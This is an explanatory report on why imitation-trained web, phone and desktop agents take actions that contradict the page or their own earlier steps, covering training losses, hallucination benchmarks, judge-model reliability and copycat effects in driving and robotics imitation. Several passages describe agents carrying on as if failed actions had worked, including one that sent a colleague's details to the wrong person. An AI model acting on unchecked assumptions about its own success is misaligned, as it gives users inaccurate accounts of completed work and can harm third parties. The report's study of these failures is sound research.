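# Why AI agents trained by imitation act against the page in front of them and their own earlier steps

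## What an interface agent sees, how it is trained, and the error in question

An interface agent is a language model that operates a website, an app or a whole desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling, one step at a time. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, and a controlling program carries out the operations that the model outputs. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate recorded sequences of operations. Agents trained this way sometimes click a button that is not on the page, repeat a step they have already finished, or carry on as if a failed step had worked, even though the page and the record of their earlier steps were in the model's input. This report uses the term *operative hallucination* for such an action.

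### The loop

The agent works in a loop. Developers can find versions of it in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide to building agents on that company's models, and in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The controlling program puts the task, the current page and the history of earlier steps into the model's input.
2. The model outputs an action, such as a click on a particular button, often with a sentence or two of reasoning.
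3. The program performs the action in the browser or on the desktop.
4. The program captures the page as it now stands and adds the action to the history.
5. The cycle starts again, and it ends when the model gives a final answer instead of an action or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The model can receive the page in several forms. One is HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. Raw HTML is long and mostly irrelevant to the task, so *AutoWebGLM* (Lai, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a web agent built on a six-billion-parameter model, prunes it before the model reads it. A more compact form is the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the tree lists each element on its own line with its role (link, textbox, button), its label and a reference code the model uses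 to click it. The tree often has nothing useful for content such as drawings or embedded video, so for these the agent needs a screenshot, on which it picks out a target by coordinates. *A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing agents into those that read text, those that read screenshots and those that read both.

Agents differ in what history they receive. AutoWebGLM's model received a list of its previous commands. According to *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (2026), existing phone agents keep all their earlier reasoning and actions as text but only the last few screenshots, to save space. Twenty steps into a task, such an agent no longer has the screenshot from step three, only its own account of what it did there, so any error in that account remains in its history.

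Put together, the agent's behaviour is a function, which researchers call a policy and write as π:

a = π(task, page, history)

where a is the next action. Strictly, π gives a probability to every possible action, and the agent takes a likely one.

### What imitation training rewards

Interface agents trained by imitation learn from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of pages and operations that complete a task. For AutoWebGLM, twenty annotators spent a month working on assigned websites while a browser plug-in logged their actions. Newer projects often have a model produce the recordings. *UI-Mate* (2026), for instance, let an agent attempt tasks in prepared environments and filtered the attempts before training on them.

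Training then cuts each recording into single steps. A step becomes one example, made up of the task, the page at that moment, the history so far and the action that came next. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower the loss

L = −E[log π(a | task, page, history)]

where a is now the recorded action and E is the average over all recorded steps. If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum behind the average. At a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The loss falls to zero only when the model is certain of the recorded action at every step.

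The loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions. It doesn't measure whether a click worked or the task got done, and predicting an equally good action that the demonstrator didn't take doesn't lower it. The page and the history appear only as conditions, to the right of the bar. A model that predicts the recorded actions by reading the page therefore has the same loss as one that predicts them equally well from the task alone.

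Language models produce text piece by piece, so developers apply the formula to each piece of the recorded response, which usually contains written reasoning as well as the action. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the loss in this form, conditioned on the task, the interaction history and the current screen. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) states that screenshots and the results of operations serve only as context, so the model does not learn to predict them. This loss therefore gives the model no direct practice at predicting what a click will do to a page.

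Imitation is no longer the only stage of training, but it still tends to be the first. UI-Mate follows it with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in a live environment and is updated using a reward for completing the task. NorthCUA does the same, but only after imitation on more than 100,000 recorded runs, which contain over four million interface steps in total, and then on about 3,000 longer runs. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with an agent that already has any habits it learned from the recordings.

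### Two errors on a booking form

A simple invented example illustrates the error. A person wants to fly from Oslo to Lisbon on 12 March. The booking site has already filled in Oslo and the date, so the person types "Lisbon" into the destination field and clicks Search, and a list of flights appears. A recording of these steps yields two training examples. In the first, the destination field is empty and the action to imitate is typing "Lisbon". In the second, the form is complete, the history includes that typing, and the action to imitate is clicking Search.

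Later the trained agent receives the same task on the same site, but this time the date field starts out empty. The agent types "Lisbon" and clicks Search. The search fails, and the next page in the model's input, written out as an accessibility tree, is this:

```
1  textbox  From             Oslo
2  textbox  To               Lisbon
3  textbox  Departure date   (empty)
   alert    Please choose a departure date
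4  button   Search
```

The history holds two entries, the typing in field 2 and the click on button 4. The sensible next action is to type the date into field 3. The agent clicks Search again. That click makes sense only on a form with a date in it, and the input contains an empty date field, an alert about the empty field and a record of the same click one step earlier. (Arguably the first click on Search was already an error of this kind, since the field was just as empty then.)

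An agent can also repeat a finished step without triggering an alert or getting stuck. Suppose the task calls for tickets for two adults, and the form starts at one. The agent clicks the plus sign beside "Adults", so the page now shows "Adults: 2" and the history includes the click. The agent then clicks the plus sign again and searches for tickets for three people. The page changes after every click and the run ends normally, so the only trace of the mistake is a price that is too high.

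Both patterns occur in real systems, although the noisy one is much easier to find. *BrowserForge* (2026) breaks down 100 runs by a four-billion-parameter agent on tasks from live websites. In 29 runs the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page stayed unchanged, and in another 22 it kept going back to earlier pages. Including runs that ended in repeated scrolling, 71 of the 100 failed through unproductive repetition, while the agent completed 11. The click loops usually started with a click that missed its target, so only the failure to react to the unchanged page resembles the booking error. The rule for detecting loops would also have missed the extra adult.

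*GUITester* (2026) comes closer to separating the two faults, because the agents had to find defects in apps and some of the buttons did not work. Two agents, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, repeated the same action on a broken button until the system's stopping rule ended the run. Repeating it once is reasonable, since an app may be slow, but the agents could not tell a slow button from a broken one and kept clicking.

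*WebCoT* (2025) describes a fine-tuned web agent that tried to click something that was not there, element number 11 on a page where the numbering stopped at 5.

### Where the diagnosis comes from

The idea that imitation training itself produces these errors goes back to the AutoWebGLM paper. Lai and colleagues trained their model on human demonstrations, with GPT-4 adding the reasoning for each step afterwards. They wrote that, because of the nature of supervised training, the model tries to mimic the reasoning and the operations but "sometimes overlooks the webpage's state and preceding operation sequences", and so hallucinates. They called the resulting errors "operative illusions" and proposed further training on pairs of right and wrong actions to reduce them.

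Lai and colleagues give this diagnosis in a sentence or two, without a measurement to support it. They did not count how often the supervised model overlooked something, or compare it on this point with the same model before imitation training. A later table of failures includes hallucinations, but the category is undefined, and the table describes the system as a whole rather than the supervised stage. The diagnosis may well be a fair impression from people who had watched many runs.

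The prompt in the paper's appendix contains the simplified HTML of the page, the previous commands, the open tabs, the scroll position and the task. Lai and colleagues included the previous commands specifically to keep the agent from getting stuck in a loop after a failed operation. If their diagnosis is right, the model had the information that would have prevented the error, but that information had too little influence on its actions. A better view of the page would therefore not obviously solve the problem.

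That describes the prompt's design and may not hold for a particular failure. The list of previous commands records what the agent did but not whether it worked. Pruning the HTML could also, in principle, remove an error message along with the clutter. We have to check what the model actually received before calling a mistake neglect.

Several common failures would not pass that check, because in each the agent acts against the page without having seen its current state. To save time, Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model return a batch of actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a key press. The model then chooses the typing before it can see what the click did. Pages also change while a model is working out its answer, and *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) deals with actions that were correct for the page the agent had observed but out of date by the time the program executed them.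 A reference code from an accessibility tree can go stale in the same way.

Some reports don't establish whether the cause is lack of access or neglect. In its guide for developers, Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results". It suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and use it to judge whether the step succeeded. Taking the screenshot would fix a lack of access, and judging it would fix neglect, so the advice is sound in either case but doesn't show which is the cause. The guide covers a tool released in August 2026, so the problem is not limited to the small models of 2024.

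Ning and colleagues repeat AutoWebGLM's diagnosis in their survey, but word it as though the cause were settled. In summarizing that system's training, they write of "hallucination caused by neglecting important states or operations". They cite AutoWebGLM for the training method and add no experiment, count or example of their own, so the survey is not independent evidence for the diagnosis.

At least three explanations could account for this apparent neglect. The agent may have learned a shortcut. In recordings like the one above, "destination typed, so click Search" predicts the next action perfectly, so checking the date field would not reduce the training loss. The recordings may also have gaps. The demonstrator never ran into the error message, so an agent whose own actions lead to it is in a state the recordings don't cover. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026)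 makes the general point that expert recordings provide no effective supervision for such states. Or the fault may lie in the base model, before any imitation training. The best illustration comes from *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026). They gave a general-purpose model a list of the actions available on a page, without first training it on demonstrations, and found that it would still choose a "Search" element that was not on the list.

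## How the error is defined and counted

Researchers first used the word hallucination for text, such as a summary containing a fact that its source lacks. An agent's output is an action, and a click on Search is neither true nor false, so a definition has to name something the action can conflict with. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a collection of test cases for agents, name three parts of the model's input:

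- the task instruction, as when the agent pursues a goal the user did not set;
- the interaction history, as when it redoes a finished step or ignores an earlier result;
- the current observation, as when it clicks a button the page does not have, or assumes it has reached a page it has not.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) presents this scheme as the point where the term "hallucination" moved from single answers to actions taken over many steps. The hallucinations relevant here are actions that conflict with the agent's history or observation. Misunderstanding the user's request is a separate problem.

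### Wrong actions and hallucinated actions

In this scheme, hallucinated actions are always wrong, but many wrong actions have other causes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent may not know the software and pick a button at random, it may plan badly, or it may have lost part of the history because the input grew too long. On the booking site, clicking Search again despite an alert about the missing date is a hallucinated action. If the agent books a flight with an eleven-hour layover because its plan left out sorting the list by duration, the action is poor but not hallucinated.

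The definition covers actions that contradict the page or the agent's earlier steps, but not the failure to check them. If an agent never looks at the date field and clicks Search on a form where the date happens to be filled in, the action is correct, so it isn't counted as hallucinated.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, a set of tests and training data for agents that work from screenshots, define the error by what it costs. An action a is hallucinated if both of these hold:

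π(a | s) > π(a* | s)

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

s is the information the agent has (the task, the current screen and the history), and a* is the best action given that information. Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a and then acting as well as possible, using only the information the agent gets. The first line holds if the agent gives the bad action a higher probability than the best one. The second holds if the bad action's expected reward is lower than the best action's by more than a tolerance δ.

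Jin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that has the same information, because the person or program that made the recording may have known more. Suppose a screen shows two icons, nothing in the input indicates which one opens the archive, and a wrong click ends the task. The demonstrator knew the app and clicked the right one. For the agent, each icon has a value of 0.5, so whichever it clicks, the loss is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the click is not a hallucination. If the agent were compared with the demonstrator, who always succeeds, a wrong click would have a loss of 1. Jin and colleagues don't want to count that click as an error, because more care would not have helped the agent avoid it.

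Nobody can compute Q for a real app, so Jin and colleagues instead rely on human experts who see only what the agent saw.

That substitution changes which actions count as errors, because the formula taken literally would not count the booking error. Q assumes that the agent acts optimally after the action being scored. An agent that clicks Search a second time and then fills in the date still books the flight, so the second click doesn't lower Q unless the reward penalises extra steps. The human annotators count an action that ignores the history, whether or not the agent could have recovered from it.

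### Three borderline cases

The two definitions differ on icons without text labels. Suppose an agent clicks a gear without knowing that gears mean settings. Under the MIRAGE-Bench definition, the agent lacks knowledge of the software, so the click is wrong but doesn't count as this kind of error. Jin and colleagues do count it, because they have a category for misreading what an element does and an expert looking at the same screen would have known. If no expert could identify the icon, neither definition counts the click. The agent's history can make it count, though. If the agent clicked the icon two steps ago and a help page opened, clicking it again to find the settings contradicts that history.

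An agent's error on a partly loaded page is easier to classify when the page looks unfinished. Jin and colleagues count starting the task while a loading icon is still turning as a misreading of the screen. If the page looks complete but the rest loads a second later, the agent had no way to tell that it was unfinished.

It is harder to say what an agent should do when a click seems to have had no effect. MIRAGE-Bench accepts waiting or clicking again after one failure. After three identical clicks, it counts a fourth as a hallucination, because Zhang and colleagues judge that three is already more than a person would normally try. The line between a reasonable retry and an error is therefore partly a convention. On the booking form, even one repeat is an error, because the alert shows what is missing.

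Neither definition counts a repeated step as an error if a program has cut the record of that step from the input. But Jin and colleagues describe an agent that had copied a web address earlier in its task. The address was no longer in the history the agent received when it had to paste it, so the agent made one up from text on the current screen. They count this as a hallucination because the agent failed to notice that it did not know the address. The made-up address contradicts nothing in the input, however, so it is an invention and not an operative hallucination in the narrow sense.

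### Testing a single frozen decision

All of these verdicts depend on knowing exactly what the model received. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments, including copies of websites, a simulated software company and a set of coding problems. They looked for circumstances in which agents repeatedly went wrong. When they found one, they froze the run just before the risky decision and stored the model's complete input, so that any model could be given the same input and produce its next action without anyone rebuilding the website. They kept a case only if the input contained enough evidence for the right decision.

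Two of the circumstances the researchers tested match the errors on the booking form. The first is a page that fails to change. In the simulated company, an agent has to write to several colleagues about invalid passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tries to open its conversation with Mark Johnson, but the command is malformed and the page doesn't change. The agent continues as if it had switched and sends Mark's details to Mike. To create more cases like this, the researchers found steps in other runs where an agent switched conversations and replaced the page that followed with a copy of the page before.

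The other is a history full of repetition. A script searched runs on the copied websites for identical commands in a row, and the researchers checked by hand that the site had not caused the repetition. They took snapshots after the third repetition and after the sixth. In one snapshot, an agent is looking for an order dated 19 April 2023. It decides it must go to page 2 of the order list, then back to page 1, then to page 2 again, and each time it clicks element 1492, which does not exist.

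A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scores each response from 0 to 2.

| Score | After a page that did not change | After repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent notes that its last action had no effect, and retries, waits or tries something else | The agent notes the repetition and does something else |
| 1 | It responds suitably without mentioning the failure | It does something else without mentioning the repetition |
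| 0 | It carries on as if the action had worked | It repeats the action again |

Two averages summarise the scores. With C as the set of snapshots and U(c) as the utility of the response to snapshot c,

utility score = (1/|C|) Σ U(c)

hallucination rate = (1/|C|) Σ 1[U(c) = 0]

where the last term is 1 if the utility is zero and 0 otherwise. The published utility scores lie between 0 and 1, so U(c) must be half the judge's score. That makes it possible to work backwards. On pages that did not change, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a utility score of 0.686 and a hallucination rate of 0.205, which means that about 58% of its responses were fully sound, 22% were in between and 21% were hallucinated.

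This was the best result in that setting. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had the worst, at 56%. The rates for repetitive histories range from 21% to 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the lowest, but some snapshots were too long for it, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 23% is a more reliable low end. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse there, at 33%.

These percentages measure how often a model fails at moments the researchers chose because agents fail at them, so they don't mean that a fifth or a half of ordinary steps go wrong. In the repetitive snapshots, most of the tested models were also placed in a loop that another model had started, and they might not have got into it themselves.

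The samples are also small. The rates for unchanged pages are consistent with a set of about 78 snapshots, so a gap of five percentage points is about four cases. The rates also change with the setting that controls randomness in the model's output. The main results come from models that always choose the likeliest output. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4o sample more freely, its rate on repetitive histories fell from 35% to an average of 23%, with a standard deviation of about ten points over three runs. The rate for DeepSeek's chat model rose from 42% to 47%.

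An agent can have a low error rate because it overlooked part of the page. Zhang and colleagues also added pop-up advertisements to the pages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, never fell for one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 15% of cases. The researchers suggest that the weaker models overlooked the pop-ups, which came at the end of a long page description.

The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human scores on 76% of 160 responses, which were spread roughly evenly over the three scores. It identified 79% of the responses that people had scored 0, the score for hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an alternative judge, had a similar overall agreement rate of 77% but identified 90% of the hallucinations. Rearranging the sections and headings of the judge's prompt, without changing their content, changed o4-mini's verdict in 12% of cases under one arrangement and 22% under another.

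The prompt for unchanged pages is also incomplete because it omits the page itself. It contains only the agent's reasoning, its current and previous actions, and a statement that the page did not change. The judge can therefore recognise when an agent writes as if its click had worked, but can't check whether the new click goes to the right place.

All the models in these results date from 2024 and 2025, and their error rates can't be applied to current models. More recent evidence uses different categories. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model, on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A judge model found that the agent had misread the visible screen in 73.1% of these failures, for example by believing that a closed menu was open. The problem therefore persisted in at least one 2026 model, but the study doesn't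 show how common it is in the largest models. The paper also gives no separate figure for agents that assume a failed action succeeded, because it counts those cases together with bad plans and early stopping.

### Screening the judges

Jin and colleagues try to fix the weakness of judge models by using them to count errors only after they pass a test. The test requires a finer classification than right or wrong, so they first sorted existing agents' failures into eight subtypes, four of perception and four of reasoning.

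| Subtype | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen state | The condition of the screen as a whole | It acts while the content is still loading |
| Element existence | Whether something is there | It clicks a back arrow in an empty corner |
| Element attribute | What an element looks like, does or responds to | It clicks a control that needs a long press |
| Element relation | Where an element is | It means to open the three-dot menu and clicks the empty space nearby |
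| Instruction | An order for the current step | It opens the settings when the order was to click the first slide |
| Context | The history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning | It tries to enter the third digit of a PIN when it has already entered three |
| Logic | An inference within its reasoning | It decides to go back in order to reach the meeting information, which does not follow |
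| Fact | Knowledge of the outside world | It takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

Operative hallucinations fall mostly under screen state, element existence and context. These subtypes overlap. The PIN error belongs under both screen state and context, because the screen and the history both show that three digits have been entered. A click that lands beside its target, however, is often just poorly aimed and may not conflict with the agent's interpretation of the page.

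The researchers then labelled a set of agent responses themselves, allowing up to three subtypes for each, and gave the same responses to candidate judges. A judge's credibility is the share of responses for which its answer matches one of the researchers' labels. The panel consisted of Gemini 3 Flash (0.81), ByteDance's Seed-1.8 (0.69) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL Plus (0.60). It rates agents only on whether a response contains a hallucination, not on which subtype it is. The three judges agreed with the researchers on this in 90%, 79% and 76% of cases, respectively.

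This procedure is more careful than trusting a judge without testing it, but the judges partly shaped the labels they were tested against. Where several judges consistently disagreed with a label, the annotators reviewed the case, and if they all found the judges' answer reasonable, they added it to the accepted labels. Jin and colleagues defend this as a way of correcting human mistakes, and some of the changes surely did that, but the final labels are still not independent of the judges. The scores also depend on who did the labelling. Seed-1.8 was right on 84% of one annotator's cases and 62% of another's, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 90% on both.

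Overall accuracy also hides the false alarms. Jin and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash detects 94.3% of the hallucinated responses and that 91% of its alarms are justified. Together with the accuracy of 90%, this implies that about two thirds of the test cases are hallucinations and that the judge flags about a fifth of the sound ones. If p is the true share of hallucinated responses, the share it reports will be roughly

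0.94 p + 0.20 (1 − p)

This gives 57% for an agent that hallucinates half the time, which is close to the true rate, but 20% for an agent that never hallucinates. The real error is probably smaller, because the researchers deliberately included sound responses that look wrong, and ordinary sound responses should cause fewer false alarms. Even so, if the rate measured with such a judge is low, most of it could be false alarms.

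### What each way of counting misses

Judge models are one of three common ways to count these errors. Another is a mechanical check, in which a program lists the elements on the page, or the actions they allow, and flags any action that is not on the list. Aghzal and colleagues used this check on 2,071 actions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites and found that 32.6% were not on the list. The third is the step success rate, which is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the recorded one.

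| What the agent does | Mechanical check | Step success rate | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks element 11 on a page with five elements | Flags it | Counts a mismatch | Should flag it |
| Clicks Search again under the alert | Misses it | Never tests it, because the recording has no such page | Should flag it |
| Clicks the plus sign again when there are already two adults | Misses it | Counts a mismatch, like any other error | Should flag it if the history is in its prompt |
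| Presses Enter instead of clicking Search on a complete form | Accepts it if the list includes the key | Counts a mismatch | Should accept it |

The mechanical check gives the same result every time and doesn't require anyone to judge what the agent meant. But it detects only invented elements, so a click on a real but inappropriate button passes. In one MIRAGE-Bench task, an agent running on GPT-4o was asked to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which did not exist. It selected the "Company" column instead, which a mechanical check would have passed because that column was real.

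The check can also be too severe. An agent that writes 339 for a button whose code is a339 has probably found the right button and miscopied the code. Zhang and colleagues left such cases out of their tests because the cause was ambiguous. An agent that clicks by coordinates names no element, so the program must first determine what is under the cursor, and even that doesn't show what the agent meant to click.

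Step success rates are easy to compute from most datasets of recordings. Like the training loss, though, they wrongly count a good alternative to the demonstrator's action as an error. Jin and colleagues collected examples of such alternatives, all of which would have worked: an agent used the phone's back command where the demonstrator had tapped an arrow, chose a search suggestion instead of typing the whole query, or clicked the icon next to a label instead of the label.

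Such a test can also miss errors, which is the more serious fault here. At every step, the agent receives the demonstrator's page and history. The date on the booking form is therefore always filled in, so an agent that ignores the date field can get full marks and still fail when the field is empty.

Only a judge model can take account of what the agent was trying to do, but its verdicts get less reliable as the judging gets harder. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recorded runs of tool-using agents and asked fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each run contained one. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so always giving it would have scored 50%. The planted errors were chosen to be subtle, and the judges had to search a whole run without knowing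 what kind of error to expect, so the results don't contradict the higher figures from MIRAGE-Bench, where the prompt describes the danger. But they suggest that a judge will miss many errors in ordinary runs.

Judges agree with people more often on the easier question of whether an agent completed its task. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, reports about 90% agreement for its judge, which also uses the requests that the browser sent to the site. An agent that clicks Search four times and then finds the right flight still counts as a success.

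### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an error rate of 32.6% in the study by Aghzal and colleagues and 41.6% in MIRAGE-Bench, and a version of it that reads screenshots had a rate of 57.5% in HalluClear. These rates don't show that reading screenshots makes the model worse, because the studies measured errors differently. Aghzal and colleagues checked every action in ordinary runs but counted only one kind of error. MIRAGE-Bench counted several kinds, some of them in coding tasks, at moments selected for their danger. HalluClear used queries that it describes as error-prone, and its categories include bad aim and ignorance of geography.

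Changing the judge alone can also change the result. Gemini 3 Flash found hallucinations in 54% of responses from GUI-Owl-7B, a model built to operate phones and computers, while Seed-1.8 found them in 39% of the same responses. Jin and colleagues publish each judge's rate next to its credibility, so readers can at least see the disagreement.

Then there is the unit. If an agent misreads the page at a share h of its steps, independently each time, the share of tasks of n steps with at least one misreading is

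1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2.6% chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has a 73% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. Choi and colleagues labelled whole tasks on OSWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, and single actions on AgentNetBench, a test made from recorded screenshots. Misreadings of the screen came to 73.1% on OSWorld and 45.1% on AgentNetBench. A modest error rate per step could have produced the higher OSWorld figure. Because the tasks differ as well as the unit being labelled, the two figures can't be converted into each other.

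Comparing an agent before and after a change in its training, using the same cases and judge, avoids all but one of these difficulties. The judges in MIRAGE-Bench and HalluClear still read the agent's written reasoning along with its action, so training that changes how the agent writes could change the verdicts even when its actions stay the same.

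## First explanation: imitation rewards shortcuts

The shortcut past the date field never failed in the invented booking recordings, but real recordings vary more. Suppose that in a large set of them, the next step after someone types a destination is a click on Search 95% of the time. In the other 5%, a different step is needed, for example because a date is missing or a cookie notice covers the button.

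If a model ignores the page, the best it can do is give Search a probability of 0.95 every time and leave 0.05 for the alternative. Its average loss on these steps is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

in nats, the unit of loss that goes with natural logarithms. A model that reads the page perfectly has a loss of zero, so ignoring the page costs 0.20 nats per step. That isn't much. A model that began by splitting its probability evenly between the two actions would have a loss of 0.69, and the rule "destination typed, so click Search" would remove about 70% of it. The rule needs a single fact from the history. To remove the rest, the model has to learn to recognise an empty field, a cookie notice and every other exception, and each of these might come up in one step in a hundred. Steps that follow a typed destination are also only a fraction of the data. If they make up a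 tenth of it, the shortcut adds 0.02 nats to the overall average.

On more recordings from the same sites, the model that ignores the page matches the demonstrator at 95% of these steps. On a site where the exception occurs 40% of the time, the model still clicks Search every time, so it is wrong 40% of the time.

The arithmetic proves only that a model can score well this way. Researchers who train simulated cars and robots by imitation have found policies that do, and have measured how much worse they perform as a result.

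### When more information makes an imitator worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how an imitator can mistake something that merely accompanies an expert's action for its cause. In its example, two networks learn to brake by imitating a human driver. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other fails to brake because it relies on the light, which comes on only after the car brakes.

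They reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In one condition, the imitator also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. In the other, it did not. The networks and demonstrations were identical, and both kinds of imitator predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly. In live play, the imitators without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator given the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

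De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment in which another group trained cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of each car's past positions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

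The margins of error on interventions and collisions are wide, but all three driving measures show a difference in the same direction, and the prediction measure shows the opposite. In an interface agent, the list of earlier actions could serve as the same kind of shortcut as the brake light.

### The copycat problem

In a recording used for training, a driver waits at a red light for many frames and then moves off. The rule "repeat the driver's last action" predicts every action but one, yet a car that follows it never leaves the junction. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover past actions from its input.

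One study looked for copying in six simulated robots, each controlled by an imitator that saw only the joint positions at the last two moments. A small network then predicted each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, it predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's, with an error about eight times smaller for the hopping robot and nearly forty times smaller for the humanoid. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because an imitator that learns an average action will behave more smoothly than an expert whose actions are partly random. But the imitators with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward relative to the expert, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started moving.

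Dropping the history would prevent copying but would also remove information the robots need, such as speed. Wen and colleagues instead tried to remove only the harmful part. In their method, an encoder turns the recent observations into a set of features e. A second network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from e and the correct next action together, and training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail. Formally, the encoder maximises

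H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the features and the next action are known. Giving the adversary the next action matters. When the expert really does continue as before, the two actions share information, and the encoder has no reason to discard what they share. The full method also limits how much information passes through the features in total. The table gives average rewards for four of the six tasks, with higher numbers better.

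| Task | Latest observation only | Two observations | Two, with dropout on the earlier one | Two, with the adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |

A second observation helped in five of the six tasks even without any remedy, so history doesn't always make an imitator worse, but it helped far less than it could have. Imitation training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions. With the adversary alone, the hopping robot's error on held-out actions rose about tenfold, yet its reward rose from 293 to 683.

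The dropout column shows the results of a simpler remedy, which randomly blanks out the history during training so that the policy can't depend on it. Here it did worse than leaving the history alone in five of the six tasks. De Haan and colleagues had found that it helped in three of their five tasks, though less than their own method. That method trains one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then runs it with different subsets of the inputs and keeps the subset that earns the most reward. For the hill car and the hopping robot, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. But the method needs live practice and inputs that divide neatly into separate variables, and a web page hardly divides that way.

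Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, train the part of the network that processes past images to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, instead of the action itself. They pass its features to a policy that also sees the current image. While a driver keeps going straight, the change is zero whatever the previous action was, so knowing that action helps little. To predict the moment of braking, the network has to find what made the driver brake. The method outperformed earlier remedies in a driving simulator and on simulated robots. Clicks can't be subtracted from one another the way steering angles can, so a version for interface agents would have to predict something else, perhaps whether the next action departs from the usual sequence.

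*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025), a newer driving study with far more data, tested a planner trained by imitation on about 487,000 recorded traffic scenes. In simulation, the planner reached the original destination in 51% of 3,888 test scenes. The researchers then kept the first second of each recording but added other destinations that required a turn or lane change. The planner reached these destinations in 21% of about 9,100 cases. It proposes six paths at a time, and when a program always picked the path that ended nearest the destination, the rate rose to 31%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of cases and road departures from 9% to 27%.

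These figures are weaker evidence of copying than the title suggests. The planner's input included past movements and the map but not the destination, so it could not determine that it should turn. Most of the drop from 51% to 21% is therefore due to lack of access rather than neglect. Even in the 31% result, the destination was used only to filter paths the planner had already generated.

### What the argument needs

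On the loss alone, the page-blind model in the booking example is the inferior one, if only by 0.20 nats. In general, the lowest loss a model can reach without the page exceeds the lowest it can reach with the page by

I(a ; page | task, history)

the average information that the page gives about the next action once the task and history are known. This quantity is never negative. With unlimited recordings that cover every case, a model able to represent the right rule, and training that finds it, the imitation loss favours reading the page. So the loss can't explain the neglect without help from limited data, limited capacity or a bias in how models learn.

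Limited data matters because it lets a model memorise rare exceptions. Suppose a dataset contains 200 steps that follow a typed destination, and only ten call for something other than Search. A model can memorise those ten by website name and reach a training loss near zero without learning anything about empty date fields. That would be ordinary overfitting, and it would produce a high loss on new recordings. Chuang and colleagues stress that the copycat problem is different from overfitting because the loss is also low on held-out recordings, which contain the same shortcut.

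Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for the robots, whose networks had only a few layers, than for a language model with billions of parameters that could read error messages before it was trained to click. For interface agents, a bias towards learning simple rules first seems more likely. If training has this bias, the model learns "click Search" early, which removes most of the loss and leaves little to teach it to read the page. But none of the driving or robotics experiments isolates such a bias.

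More data helps only if it includes exceptions to the shortcut. If the form is complete in every recording, the information above is zero for the date field, and adding more such recordings doesn't change that. The shortcut then causes harm only under distribution shift, when the agent reaches pages that the demonstrator never saw.

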